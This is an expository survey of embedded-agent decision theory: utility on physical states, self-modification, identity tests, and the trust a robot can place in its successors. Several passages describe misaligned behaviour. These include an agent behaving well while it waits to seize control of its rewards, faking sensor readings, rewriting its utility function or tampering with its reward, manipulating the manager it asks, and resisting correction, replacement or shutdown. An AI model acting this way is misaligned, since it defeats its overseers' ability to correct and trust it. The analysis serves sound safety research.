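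Suppose people hand out the rewards themselves and penalise the agent whenever they catch it interfering. The penalties may work for a while. But once the agent understands that people control its rewards, it has a reason to keep them satisfied while it looks for a way to take permanent control. Its good behaviour in the meantime is weak evidence that it shares their goals, because an agent waiting for an opportunity would behave the same way.

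More detailed and expensive sensors make faking harder, but the agent then looks for the easiest fake that still passes. Soares compares the result to Potemkin villages, the sham settlements said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. The storeroom company could add floor scales, a second camera and a daily inspection. The robot might then move the boxes to a ledge that the scales don't cover and that neither the cameras nor the inspector can see. It would clear the floor properly only if that were the easiest way to satisfy all the checks.

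Soares doubts that anyone could guarantee this, because a search for the easiest solution may find one that the designers never considered. In a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, an automated search was supposed to design a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. The circuit it found passed the test, but instead of generating the oscillation itself, it used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers.

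Part of Soares's argument applies no matter how clever the agent is. If two worlds give the agent the same observations, any utility function on observations must assign them the same value, even if the floor is clear in one and covered with boxes in the other. Better sensors can reduce the number of such pairs, but the function still can't distinguish the worlds in any that remain.

How much this matters depends on the agent and the task. If clearing the floor takes the robot ten minutes and fooling the sensors would take it a week, a score based on the sensors will work well enough. But the company is then relying on the robot not finding a quicker way to fool the sensors, which becomes harder to count on as the robot becomes more capable.

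## Utility functions defined on the agent's own physical state

A utility function on observations gives the same value to a clear floor and a good photograph of one. Orseau and Ring's framework for embedded agents instead defines utility on the agent's physical state, such as the contents of the storeroom robot's memory, and on how that state changes over time.

### How the agent becomes part of its environment

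The derivation starts with a self-modifying agent. At each step the agent outputs an action and the program it will run next, within a fixed amount of computing time and memory. The environment returns an observation but can't change the program. As in Russell and Subramanian's theory, the best agent is the initial program with the highest expected utility.

Orseau and Ring's earlier model, which included the survival agent, placed the agent's code in the environment. Their later model places the agent's memory there too, so the environment ultimately determines both. For example, a technician might install an update, or a power surge might flip a few bits.

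The agent no longer needs a separate channel for observations, because the environment can write a camera image into the agent's memory. The environment can also read a command to lift a box from that memory. Let π_t be the full contents of the agent's memory at step t, both code and data. At each step, the agent's program turns π_t into a proposal, and the environment turns the proposal into π_(t+1). Calculating a program's value requires averaging over both the proposals it might make and the environment's possible responses.

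As in the earlier model, an outside computer runs the program. The next step is to have the environment do this computing too. Producing a proposal then becomes another physical process, so the two averages merge into one. This leaves a sequence of states π₁, π₂, π₃, …, each of which the environment produces from the earlier ones. The designer no longer sets a time limit, because the environment determines how much computing happens between states.

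Write H for the sequence of states so far. Its value is

V(H) = Σ ρ(π | H) × [γ_t × u(H, π) + V(H, π)],

where the sum runs over every state π that could come next, at step t. The symbols have the following meanings:

- ρ(π | H) is the probability that the environment produces π after H.
- u(H, π) is the utility, between 0 and 1, of the sequence once π has joined it.
- γ_t is the weight that the horizon function gives to step t. The weights have a finite total.
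- V(H, π) is the value of everything after that, calculated with the same formula.

The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest V(π₁) among all programs of at most l bits.

Only the initial program needs a length limit. Without one, the best program might be infinitely long, because a longer program can include instructions for more situations. With a limit of l bits, there are at most 2^(l+1) − 1 candidates, so at least one has the highest value. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. The environment then determines the size of every later state. For example, a robot's state grows if it plugs in an extra memory board and shrinks if it loses one to a falling box.

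Unlike AIXI, an agent of this kind can in principle predict that engineers will give it new sensors or better code, and it can plan to improve the computer it runs on. But it can't assume that its memories are accurate. In a companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring show that when the environment can alter an agent's memory, some environments require truly random behaviour. For example, suppose a robot must turn right at the second of two identical aisles, but something erases its memory after it passes the first. If it always turns, it turns too early, and if it never turns, it misses both. If it turns with probability one half, it takes the correct aisle a quarter of the time.

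### No agent is best in every environment

When environments contain the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent does at least as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. Orseau and Ring show this by defining, for any agent, an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1.

Cartesian agents already face a version of this problem. If pressing the left button first causes a permanent loss in one environment, and pressing the right button first does so in another, no agent can be sure of doing well in both. But a Cartesian environment responds only to actions, so it must treat two agents that act alike the same way, whereas an environment that can read their code can reward one and punish the other.

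The value equation therefore ranks programs by their average performance under ρ. An environment that penalizes one specific program lowers that program's value only in proportion to the environment's probability.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a survival agent in Conway's Game of Life. The initial program is a square of cells, which could be 100 cells wide if l = 10,000, and the cells around it may start in any state. The agent contains a particular pattern, which they call its heart. Utility is 1 at each step where the heart persists and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. Unlike Ring and Orseau's earlier survival agent, which had to preserve its exact code, this one can change everything except its heart.

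Suppose the utility function counts 20 steps equally. A passive program has a 0.5 chance of losing its heart after 5 steps and otherwise keeps it for all 20. The expected number of steps with an intact heart is

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5.

A second program builds a shield. Building it is slightly dangerous, so the program has a 0.1 chance of losing its heart after 2 steps, but otherwise the heart lasts for all 20. Its expected number is

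0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2.

The equation selects the shield-building program. If only the first 5 steps counted, the passive program would score 5 and the shield-building program 4.7, so the equation would select the passive one.

The best program need not contain its utility and horizon functions, so the shield-builder may have no description of the heart and no count of the steps. This makes the objective easy to state from outside, but the program may have no description of its goal to use if ρ is wrong. If gliders start arriving from a direction that ρ ruled out, a program that builds its shield by a fixed routine will keep building it on the wrong side.

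The agent's boundary may also blur once the agent starts interacting with its surroundings, and the heart may drift away from its original cells. The later states π_t are then best understood as whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates. That part can be as large as the whole grid, even though the initial program is limited to l bits. In Orseau and Ring's other example, the utility function counts live cells across the whole grid.

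Suppose one program keeps its heart intact and leaves 100 live cells on the grid at every step. Another falls apart at once, and its debris keeps 300 cells alive. The heart utility ranks the first program higher, while the live-cell utility ranks the second higher. The designer would have to scale the live-cell count to fit between 0 and 1. The heart utility gives the agent's end a value of 0 and identifies survival with the persistence of one pattern. The live-cell utility assigns no value to the agent's end as such and doesn't need a definition of survival. The next section discusses how an objective should treat a second copy of the heart.

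Defining utility on physical states prevents the photograph trick only if the designer wants the state that the function rewards. The survival agent gains nothing by deceiving itself, because a picture of a heart doesn't count as a heart. But if the storeroom company rewarded its robot whenever a memory register contained the words "floor clear", the robot could write those words itself and guard the register, which is even easier than taping a photograph over the camera.

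The heart utility also rewards nothing beyond safety. In the Game of Life, a block of four live cells stays unchanged as long as nothing touches it. If the heart were such a block, the best program might build a thick wall around it and let the rest of the agent decay.

### When the agent uses the equation itself

An embedded agent's computation changes its surroundings, so calculating the consequences of its own actions involves self-reference. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by calculating the value of every program from outside and selecting the best one, π₁. The selected program handles self-reference only to the extent that doing so is worthwhile in its environment. In their view, only the process that produces π₁ makes a genuine choice. That process is typically a group of programmers, who are themselves part of the environment.

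The problem returns if the robot uses the same equation to choose its next version. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. The agent changes its behaviour or code only after proving that the change is at least as good as a default action. The paper's formula also includes a separate probability and utility for the case where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so the designer must assign that event a value.

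Suppose the new version will also act only on proofs. The current version would approve it by proving that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same mathematical theory, this would require the theory to prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent theory of this kind can do. Without such a proof, the agent can't approve even obviously safe changes. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

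Adding the trust as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent and can justify terrible decisions. Suppose the robot has to press a button at some point but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

One partial solution gives each version of the agent a slightly weaker theory than the one before, but the agent runs out of theories after a fixed number of changes. A better solution uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next sound for a limited class of statements. Fallenstein and Soares show that Orseau and Ring's kind of weighted sum can fit into this class if the utilities and weights are computable. The agent can then justify an unlimited number of changes.

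### Where the probabilities come from

The shield-building program wins in the Game of Life example because the passive one has a 0.5 chance of losing its heart. If that chance were 0.1, the passive program would keep its heart for 18.5 steps on average, compared with 18.2 for the shield-builder. The two programs tie when the chance is 0.12. Using the equation to find the best program therefore requires specifying ρ.

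This is why Soares objects that the framework takes the designers' beliefs about the environment as given. Hibbard makes a related objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike other frameworks, which calculate probabilities from a history of observations, this one makes no assumptions about observations. It can therefore describe any way of embedding an agent, but it has no formula for ρ. Hibbard concludes that the framework is not the basis of a solution. Wyeth and Hutter think it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

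Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They suggest treating it as a universal prior, like Solomonoff's, biased by what people know about the world. This is a reasonable answer in principle, and any expected-utility objective needs a source of probabilities. The storeroom company can decide to protect a certain memory block before it knows how often boxes fall.

But the gap matters more here than it does for AIXI. AIXI can start out ignorant of its environment because its definition specifies how it turns observations into actions. In Orseau and Ring's framework, ρ also has to predict what the hardware will do with the initial program. The same string of bits might be an excellent program on one computer and nonsense on another, so if ρ contained no information about the computer, the designer would have little basis for choosing between programs.

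Hibbard's alternative keeps actions and observations but gives the agent a model of itself. An agent with limited resources can't work out in advance what it would compute with a better computer, but it can calculate from its history how much utility followed each past action and train a model to predict such values. It then picks the action with the highest predicted value. Similarly, researchers can predict the strength of an improved chess program before anyone builds it, using an approximate relationship they have found between how far ahead a program searches and how well it plays.

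A self-model of this kind could learn that extra memory tends to help and losing memory tends to hurt. It would have more trouble predicting that an anvil would destroy the agent, because it could only extrapolate from minor damage.

### A universal prior over states of mind

The most direct way to fill the gap is to apply the Solomonoff prior to the sequence of states itself. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) does this for human brains. Each π_t describes the whole brain in enough detail to show how much pleasure and suffering it contains. Utility is the pleasure minus the suffering and depends only on the current state.

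Leuenberger then updates the prior on a single fact, which is that the agent's present state occurs somewhere in the sequence. This is enough, in his view, because everything the agent currently knows is already in its brain. Write K(b | a) for the length of the shortest program that computes state b when given state a. From the standpoint of state a, the utility of state b then receives a weight roughly proportional to

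2^(−K(b | a)).

If one state takes 10 more bits to compute from the present state than another does, it gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

This gives an explicit distribution, but the objective is no longer specifically about the agent's future. The states need not be in chronological order, and a state gets a high weight because it is easy to compute from the present one. The proposal also lacks a method for comparing actions, which a designer needs to choose an initial program. Leuenberger treats the sequence as already fixed by a program and expects readers to deal with the resulting puzzle about choice as they deal with free will in ordinary physics.

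### Updateless intelligence metrics

Vanessa Kosoy, who later helped to develop infra-Bayesian physicalism, attempted to supply a distribution suited to choosing programs. Kosoy's starting point was a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that scores an agent's intelligence by its expected reward under AIXI's prior. As *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* notes, the measure is inherently Cartesian. (UDT is updateless decision theory.)

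Kosoy's first version scores a program running on a particular type of computer. It uses a Solomonoff prior adjusted to favour worlds in which the computer has worked as specified for a certain time. The program can therefore rely on the hardware to some extent, while still allowing for damage or rewiring.

Kosoy later identified several problems with this version. It is hard to decide how long the period of correct operation should be. If the agent discovers even a small violation early in that period, it loses all reason to trust its own mind. For example, an agent whose specification describes a brain at the level of particle physics might find out that it is a simulation that only goes down to molecules. It would then be unable to conclude anything, even if its reasoning worked well.

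The second version is an updateless intelligence metric, and it uses two universes. In the ideal universe, X, the computer always follows its specification and no anvil can damage it. In the physical universe, Y, the computer is an ordinary object that may break. The utility function U applies only to Y. The score of a program q is

I(q) = E_T E_D E_L [U(Y) | the computer in X starts with q].

The three averages work as follows:

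1. T is a random program that generates X. Shorter programs are more likely, and only those in which the computer obeys its specification are allowed.
2. D is a random program that generates Y. It comes from the ordinary Solomonoff prior, without any update.
3. L represents uncertainty about mathematics. Once T and D are fixed, the contents of both universes are fixed too, but nobody may know what they are.

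The connection between X and Y is logical rather than physical, as in the updateless reply to the anvil problem. Suppose the process that writes the robot's program in X also occurs, less perfectly, in Y. If the process produces q in X, that is evidence that it produces something similar in Y. A program scores high if its imperfect physical copies tend to make Y go well. So if those copies are useful, a program that keeps them away from falling boxes will score higher than one that doesn't.

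Kosoy uses proofs to measure the mathematical uncertainty. Utility is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. For each digit, the method draws random strings of bits and compares how often they encode a proof that the digit is 1 with how often they encode a proof that it is 0. Shorter proofs turn up more often, so they count for more. If the method gives the first digit a probability of 1 of being a 1, the next two digits a probability of 0.5 each, and the rest a probability of 0, the expected utility is 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.6875.

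This design solves the problem of early violations, because the specification has to hold only in X. The agent can find out that its physical computer differs from the specification without losing its grounds for trusting its reasoning. A variant also makes the score independent of any particular utility function by giving the ideal computer a storage device that contains a utility function, which the agent reads at startup.

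But the objective no longer depends on the agent's own physical state. U has to assign a value to every possible universe, including ones with unfamiliar laws. For example, a designer might have a utility function for histories of the Game of Life. Kosoy suggests choosing a fixed way to decode any universe as a grid of cells, then separating the cells that obey the rules of Life from those that don't. The designer applies the original utility function to the first group and chooses another rule for the second, such as giving every violation a value of zero. The choice of decoding makes only a limited difference, because translating between simple codes adds a fixed number of bits to a program.

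The metric answers Soares and Hibbard in the sense that it replaces an unspecified ρ with explicit distributions. It defines a good program but doesn't help a designer find one. It also moves much of the difficulty into L, because a program's score depends on what its presence in one universe implies mathematically about another, and very few such implications may have proofs of practical length. Kosoy also acknowledged that overcoming the Löbian obstacle would require a more sophisticated treatment of mathematical uncertainty.

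### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective for agents that a universe such as the Game of Life simulates. Such a universe is a universal computer, because a suitable starting pattern can make it run any program. The objective, called interactivity, depends on the record of what passes through the agent's input and output cells. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) for the length of the shortest one that does so when given y. Interactivity over the next T steps is

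K(future) − K(future | past),

where "future" is the record of those T steps and "past" is the record up to now. It is high when the agent's behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour predictable.

Suppose describing the next 1,000 steps takes 800 bits from scratch but only 100 bits given the past. Interactivity is the difference, 700. If an agent repeats one movement, the description might take 20 bits from scratch and 5 given the past, for an interactivity of 15. If the record consists of 1,000 fair coin flips, knowing the past doesn't shorten the description, so interactivity is about 0. This objective therefore avoids the attraction to noise that affected Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent.

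Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent's highest achievable interactivity rises with its capacity, which is limited by the size of its internal state. Their proof of the upper limit assumes that a small agent can't generate very complex behaviour and that the agent generates the whole record, but the record also includes inputs. A very simple agent that watches a long random recording twice seems to get a high score during the second showing, because the recording is complex but the agent's past already contains all of it. A designer would probably need to exclude such cases.

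No program can calculate K in general, so the experiments used an approximation based on prediction errors. One copy of a predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and both predict the agent's future behaviour. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If these errors are 10 and 4, interactivity is 6. An agent that stops learning scores 0, since the two copies then make identical predictions.

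The experiments on this objective used no outside environment. Each agent observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chose the next one. Planning 10 steps ahead, it learned to produce sequences that were hard for the frozen predictor to predict but easy for the learning one. Agents with deep linear networks maintained their interactivity, and their actions formed a gradually changing wave. Agents with standard nonlinear (ReLU) networks did not, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, while making them deeper helped a lot.

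These results are only weak evidence about which kind of network is better in general. The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that unstable training may partly explain why the nonlinear ones failed. Nobody placed an agent inside the Game of Life, which is only an example of a suitable universe.

An agent that seeks interactivity has to keep changing, unlike a heart, which can sit behind a wall forever at the maximum heart utility. The interactivity-seeking agent also has an indirect reason to avoid destruction, since its debris is unlikely to keep producing complex behaviour that its past predicts. But the experiments show that an agent can pursue interactivity without contact with the outside world. The storeroom robot could do so by waving its arms in increasingly complex patterns while the boxes stayed on the floor. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest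 using interactivity as a test of how well agents keep learning, or as an extra reward that encourages exploration. If it is used as an extra reward, the designer still has to specify the main goal.

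## How an objective treats copies, successors and changes to the agent

Orseau and Ring's agent in the Game of Life can change everything about itself except its heart, while the survival agent gets no utility once any character of its code changes. Each objective tests whether a later object still counts as the agent, and the results differ for most of the changes an owner might want to make. *Mortal Machines* (2025) raises the general question of what mortality means for a process that people can copy, pause, reset or erase.

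### Four tests of identity

Suppose four things happen to the storeroom company's robot over several years. A technician fixes a bug in its program. Engineers replace the program with a faster one that chooses the same actions, and run it on a new computer. Someone deletes the program by accident, and a week later the company restores it from a backup onto the same computer. Finally, the company starts a second robot with a copy of the program and keeps the first one running. In each case, is the result still the original robot?

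| Test | Bug fix | Faster program, new computer | Deleted, then restored | Two running copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical code | No | No | Yes, except during the missing week | Both |
| A preserved physical part (the processor chip) | Yes | No | Yes, even during the missing week | Only the first |
| Same utility function | Yes | Yes | Yes, except during the missing week | Both |
| Same policy on all inputs | No | Yes | Yes, except during the missing week | Both |

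The code test gives the wrong answer about the bug fix and the faster program, both of which the company wants. A robot with the survival agent's utility function would have a reason to lock the technician out. The test does suit an inspector who certified the program and wants to know whether anyone has altered it since.

The chip test gives the wrong answer when the robot's program runs on a new computer and, for most purposes, when the program is deleted. A robot that cared only about its chip would have no objection to someone wiping its program. The Game of Life has no chip to follow, because cells never move and a drifting heart leaves its old cells behind. The designer has to choose between tracking one heart from step to step and checking whether the pattern occurs anywhere on the grid. The first rule gives no credit for a second heart built elsewhere, while under the second, the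 best program might build hearts across the grid and stop preserving the original.

Comparing utility functions gives the company the answers it wants about the first three changes, but the test is too lenient, because a program that stored the function and never used it would pass. The test also can't be applied to a good program that contains no explicit utility function, which Russell and Subramanian allow. Functions that refer to the agent itself cause another problem, because two robots that both value "my battery is full" have the same line of code but will compete for the same charger.

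The bug fix fails the policy test because the new program acts differently on at least one input. The test allows learning, since a policy gives an action for each history. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that standard learning algorithms follow a single policy in this sense even while their behaviour changes. But no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always choose the same actions. The test also ignores speed, so it would pass a version that took a month to choose each action.

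All four tests can miss what a user loses when the company restores the robot from a backup. If the backup is a month old, the robot has the same program, chip, utility function and policy as before, but has forgotten everything it learned that month. The company may regard this as a nuisance, while a worker who spent the month teaching the robot may think the robot they taught is gone.

With two running copies, the designer also has to decide how to count them. Suppose each robot has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking down this year. If utility is 1 when at least one copy survives, a second copy raises the expected utility from 0.9 to 0.99, and further copies add very little. Each copy is then expendable as long as another is likely to last. If utility is the number of surviving copies, two are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 90, so the robot has a reason to fill the storeroom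 with computers. (A later section covers a theory in which extra copies can never be bad.)

### The Simpleton Gambit

In Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), the agent can rewrite its own code, which the environment can read but not alter. In the Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent very high utility if it replaces itself with a simpleton, a fixed program that always takes the same action. This possibility first introduced mortality into their framework. Ring and Orseau explain in the companion paper that an agent is mortal if it can change its code so that it no longer optimises its utility function.

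The reward-seeking agent accepts the offer to become the simpleton. If it expects an average reward of 0.6 over the next 100 steps, continuing is worth 60, while the simpleton would receive 1 per step, or 100 in total. The goal-seeking agent accepts if the environment will bring about the goal sooner than the agent could. The knowledge-seeking agent also accepts, because the environment can show the simpleton more informative observations than the agent would find alone.

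Orseau and Ring could not establish whether the prediction-seeking agent would accept the offer to become a simpleton. It soon learns to predict most of what it sees, so the environment probably has little left to offer it. The survival agent refuses any such offer because the simpleton's code differs from its own.

LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* adds that an agent that wrongly believes it has received such an offer ends up with very little, because it can no longer act. In the 100-step example, if a false offer leaves the simpleton with no reward, the agent should accept only when it thinks the offer is more than 60 percent likely to be real.

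Accepting the offer isn't irrational, and it can be good for the designer. If a cleaning firm credibly promises to keep the floor clear every day once the robot has switched itself off, a robot that values a clear floor should accept, and the designer gets the clear floor they wanted. The offer is dangerous when the agent's utility differs from what the designer wanted, as when the agent is offered reward signals. The survival agent's refusal doesn't show good judgement, since it would refuse the bug fix for the same reason.

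### Three ways to value a rewritten future

Everitt and colleagues study agents that can rewrite their own goals. In their model, each action has an ordinary part, such as lifting a box, and a part that selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The agent can make any such change at any step. An objective therefore has to specify which utility function evaluates the future and which policy the agent expects to follow in it.

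They compare three answers. Let t be the present step, and let h_k be the record of ordinary actions and observations up to step k. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. The three agents maximise the following sums, with k running from t onwards:

- Hedonistic: E₀[Σ γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k)]
- Ignorant: E₀[Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k)]
- Realistic: E₁[Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k)]

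Here u_t is the agent's current utility function, and u_(k+1) is the one it will have just after step k. E₀ is an average calculated as if the agent's current policy chose every later action. E₁ is an average in which each later action comes from the policy the agent has at that point.

Suppose the storeroom robot's present function gives 1 for each step at which the floor is clear, and γ is 0.9. A perfect record is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The robot can keep the floor clear 80 percent of the time. It can also replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, after which it would have no reason to lift anything, and the floor would be clear 10 percent of the time. Counting from the first step after the replacement, the options are worth the following:

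| Agent | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic robot replaces its utility function because it evaluates the future using the new function, which assigns maximum utility to every step. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a replacement is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, even one that correctly predicts how it will behave afterwards. Their example is a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to set its own utility to 1.

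The ignorant robot is indifferent to self-modification because it expects to go on lifting boxes whatever it does to itself. The corresponding theorem states that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to every self-modification, as long as its ordinary action stays the same. It might therefore wreck its own program by accident. An agent built on the Cartesian assumption that actions never affect the agent itself will usually be ignorant in this way.

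The realistic robot loses 7 by replacing the function. It predicts that its later self would be satisfied, but its present function assigns value only to a clear floor, not to satisfaction. The replacement would affect the floor only through the robot's behaviour, which would get worse. In general, the behaviour that follows a rewrite can score at most as high, by the present function, as the best policy for that function.

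Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent may still accept harmless changes, such as a faster program that behaves in the same way. Hibbard had already shown that such an agent won't rewrite its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem drops that condition, so it also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. The theorem applies only to situations that the agent's actual choices lead to, and a later version of the agent might act badly in others.

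The theorem also covers only changes to the function, not to its inputs, so a realistic chess program might still alter the chessboard software to report a win. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward, including by changing the reward function or its inputs.

After a hedonistic agent replaces its utility function with one that gives 1 at every step, its behavior depends on how it counts the steps after shutdown. If the sum of utility stops at shutdown, every extra step adds utility, and the agent becomes a survival agent in the broad sense of caring only about continuing. Everitt and colleagues compare it to a computer virus and warn that it could be hard to stop. If the new function also gives 1 to every step after shutdown, the agent has no preference about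 being switched off.

### Where goal preservation fails or does harm

A realistic agent protects its utility function even if the designers wrote the wrong one. If the company discovers that it should have scored the robot on safety as well as tidiness, the robot will resist being corrected, since the corrected robot would clear less floor. An ignorant agent wouldn't resist, because it doesn't foresee that the correction will change its behaviour. But for the same reason, it wouldn't avoid damaging itself.

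The same conflict arises if designers intend the agent to learn its goals. Suppose the robot will ask a manager tomorrow whether to move boxes or pallets first. Its present function assigns 8 to moving boxes first and 5 to moving pallets first. If the manager is likely to choose pallets, the robot does better by not asking, or by asking in a way that encourages the manager to choose boxes. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, works out when agents have such an incentive and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Everitt and colleagues mention a milder conflict over exploration. If the designers make the robot try random actions to learn, it may rewrite itself to stop, because random actions usually lower its expected utility.

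An agent can also sometimes do better, as measured by its present utility function, by replacing that function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent might change its goals in order to bargain, make credible promises or resist blackmail, if others can at least partly observe those goals. For example, a neighbouring firm might lend the robot a forklift only if the robot's utility function gives significant weight to returning it. With the forklift, the floor would be clear 95 percent of the time, which is worth 9.5. If returning the forklift lowers this by 0.3, the robot gets 9.2 by changing its function, compared with 8 if it leaves the function alone.

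This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, which assumes that the environment's responses don't depend on the agent's modifications. Both the neighbour who reads the robot's utility function and the environment in the Simpleton Gambit violate that assumption. Orseau and Ring's agents become simpletons even though they value the future in the realistic way. The assumption seems reasonable for a program that nobody can inspect, but it is strong for an embedded agent, whose memory is a physical object that others may examine.

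A further assumption is that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, let it fall short of the best available value by up to ε at each decision. In the worst case, the loss measured from step t, after t steps in which it could modify itself, is about

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss starts at 0.01, passes 1 by step 45, and by step 67 reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have gained. The loss grows because the agent discounts future utility. If a successor will waste 1 unit of utility 44 steps from now, the agent counts that as a loss of 0.9^44, or just under 0.01, so its error tolerance allows it to install that successor. Heavier discounting makes the loss grow faster.

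Errors in what the agent knows are less dangerous in this model. If the robot optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, its worst-case loss is about 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs, because it has no reason to make its slightly wrong goal any worse. Tětek and colleagues find the same for errors in the agent's beliefs about the environment and in its discount factor.

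These are worst cases, and the model allows any self-modification at any time with nobody correcting the agent. The average imperfect agent might deteriorate much more slowly or not at all. But the result shows that near-perfect rationality gives a much weaker guarantee than perfect rationality. Tětek and colleagues also keep a boundary between agent and environment, because without one it isn't clear which changes count as self-modifications.

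### Survival as a means

The robot has the same reason to protect its computer as it has to protect its utility function. If a falling box destroys the computer, the floor will again be clear only 10 percent of the time, so the future is worth 1 instead of 8. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid the box even though its utility function doesn't mention the robot. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an intelligent system such reasons, including a reason to keep the goal itself.

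The argument depends on what would happen without the agent. Suppose the company offers to replace the robot with a newer model that keeps the floor clear 95 percent of the time. The future is then worth 9.5 with the new model and 8 with the old one, so the old robot should step aside. If the new model might turn out to have some other goal, and would then leave the floor as neglected as if nobody were working, the robot should accept only if

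9.5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 8,

where p is the probability that the new model does the job. The threshold is about 0.82. Below it, the robot has a reason to resist replacement, and it may resist a successor that is in fact better simply because it can't tell.

A robot may have no reason to preserve itself even without a better successor. If its objective counts only the next step, it gains nothing from being intact after that. A robot whose task is to clear the floor once has no further use for its computer when it has finished, unless someone might put the boxes back. If its own body counts as an object on the floor, it should remove the other objects first and then itself.

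The robot doesn't need a test of identity in any of these cases, and a successor doesn't need to share its utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives full utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy recommends. A successor whose utility function rewarded only acting like a careful storeroom robot would therefore clear the floor just as well.

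A designer who wants a particular agent to continue as an end in itself still has to choose a test for whether a later agent is the same one. For goals about the outside world, leaving survival out of the objective seems better, because the company can then repair, upgrade or replace the robot without first convincing it that the result is the same robot. The robot still needs a way to estimate p.

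### Proving that a successor can be trusted

The strictest standard for approving a successor would be a proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study agents that approve successors by a standard those successors then apply to their own, so the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. Their agent acts only after proving, in some mathematical theory T, that the action achieves the agent's goal.

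The successor is useful because it will find actions that the present agent hasn't thought of, so the agent has to trust the successor's proofs in general. The Löbian obstacle rules this out if both rely on T. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. So the agent can use T to justify trusting the successor's conclusion about an action only if T can prove that conclusion directly. If T proved that the successor's proofs were reliable for every action, it would also prove that every action clears the floor, including knocking the boxes off the shelves.

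Fallenstein and Soares avoid the problem for a limited class of statements with the sequence of theories described in the previous section. Another suggestion is to let the agent rewrite everything except the part that approves changes. Then no approver has to trust the next, which might be enough for a system that its designers intend to replace anyway. But an embedded agent can't guarantee that the approving part stays unchanged, since that part is also stored on a physical computer.

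More recent work allows a margin of error instead of requiring certainty about the successor. An earlier tiling result assumed that the agent can rely on what its future self will choose as the best action. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption and shows that the error carries over to the final result without growing. If the robot misjudges the value of its future choice by at most 0.2, it can conclude only that no self-modification is better than leaving itself alone by more than 0.2. The margin disappears only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for all the modifications it might consider. Even a small margin may matter over a long chain of successors, since losses can grow quickly in Tětek and colleagues' model.

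### Judging successors by experience

Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* uses the kind of self-model described in the previous section, which learns from the discounted utility that followed each past action. If the three utilities after an action were 1, 0 and 1, and each step counts half as much as the one before, the agent records a value of 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25 for that action. The agent can then judge a proposed change to its program like any other action, without a proof.

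The difference between hedonistic and realistic agents also matters here. Suppose an earlier version of the robot had briefly set its utility function to 1. If the record kept the values that this version calculated, the self-model would learn to assign a high value to rewriting the function again. To avoid this, the agent has to recalculate old values with its present function. Hibbard also uses the framework to propose a way to stop agents from corrupting the source of their rewards in the environment.

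Experience is a weaker basis for trust than proof. The robot can learn from ten small updates that updates tend to help, but they are weak evidence about a successor with a completely new design, or about one that behaves well only until it has replaced the old robot.

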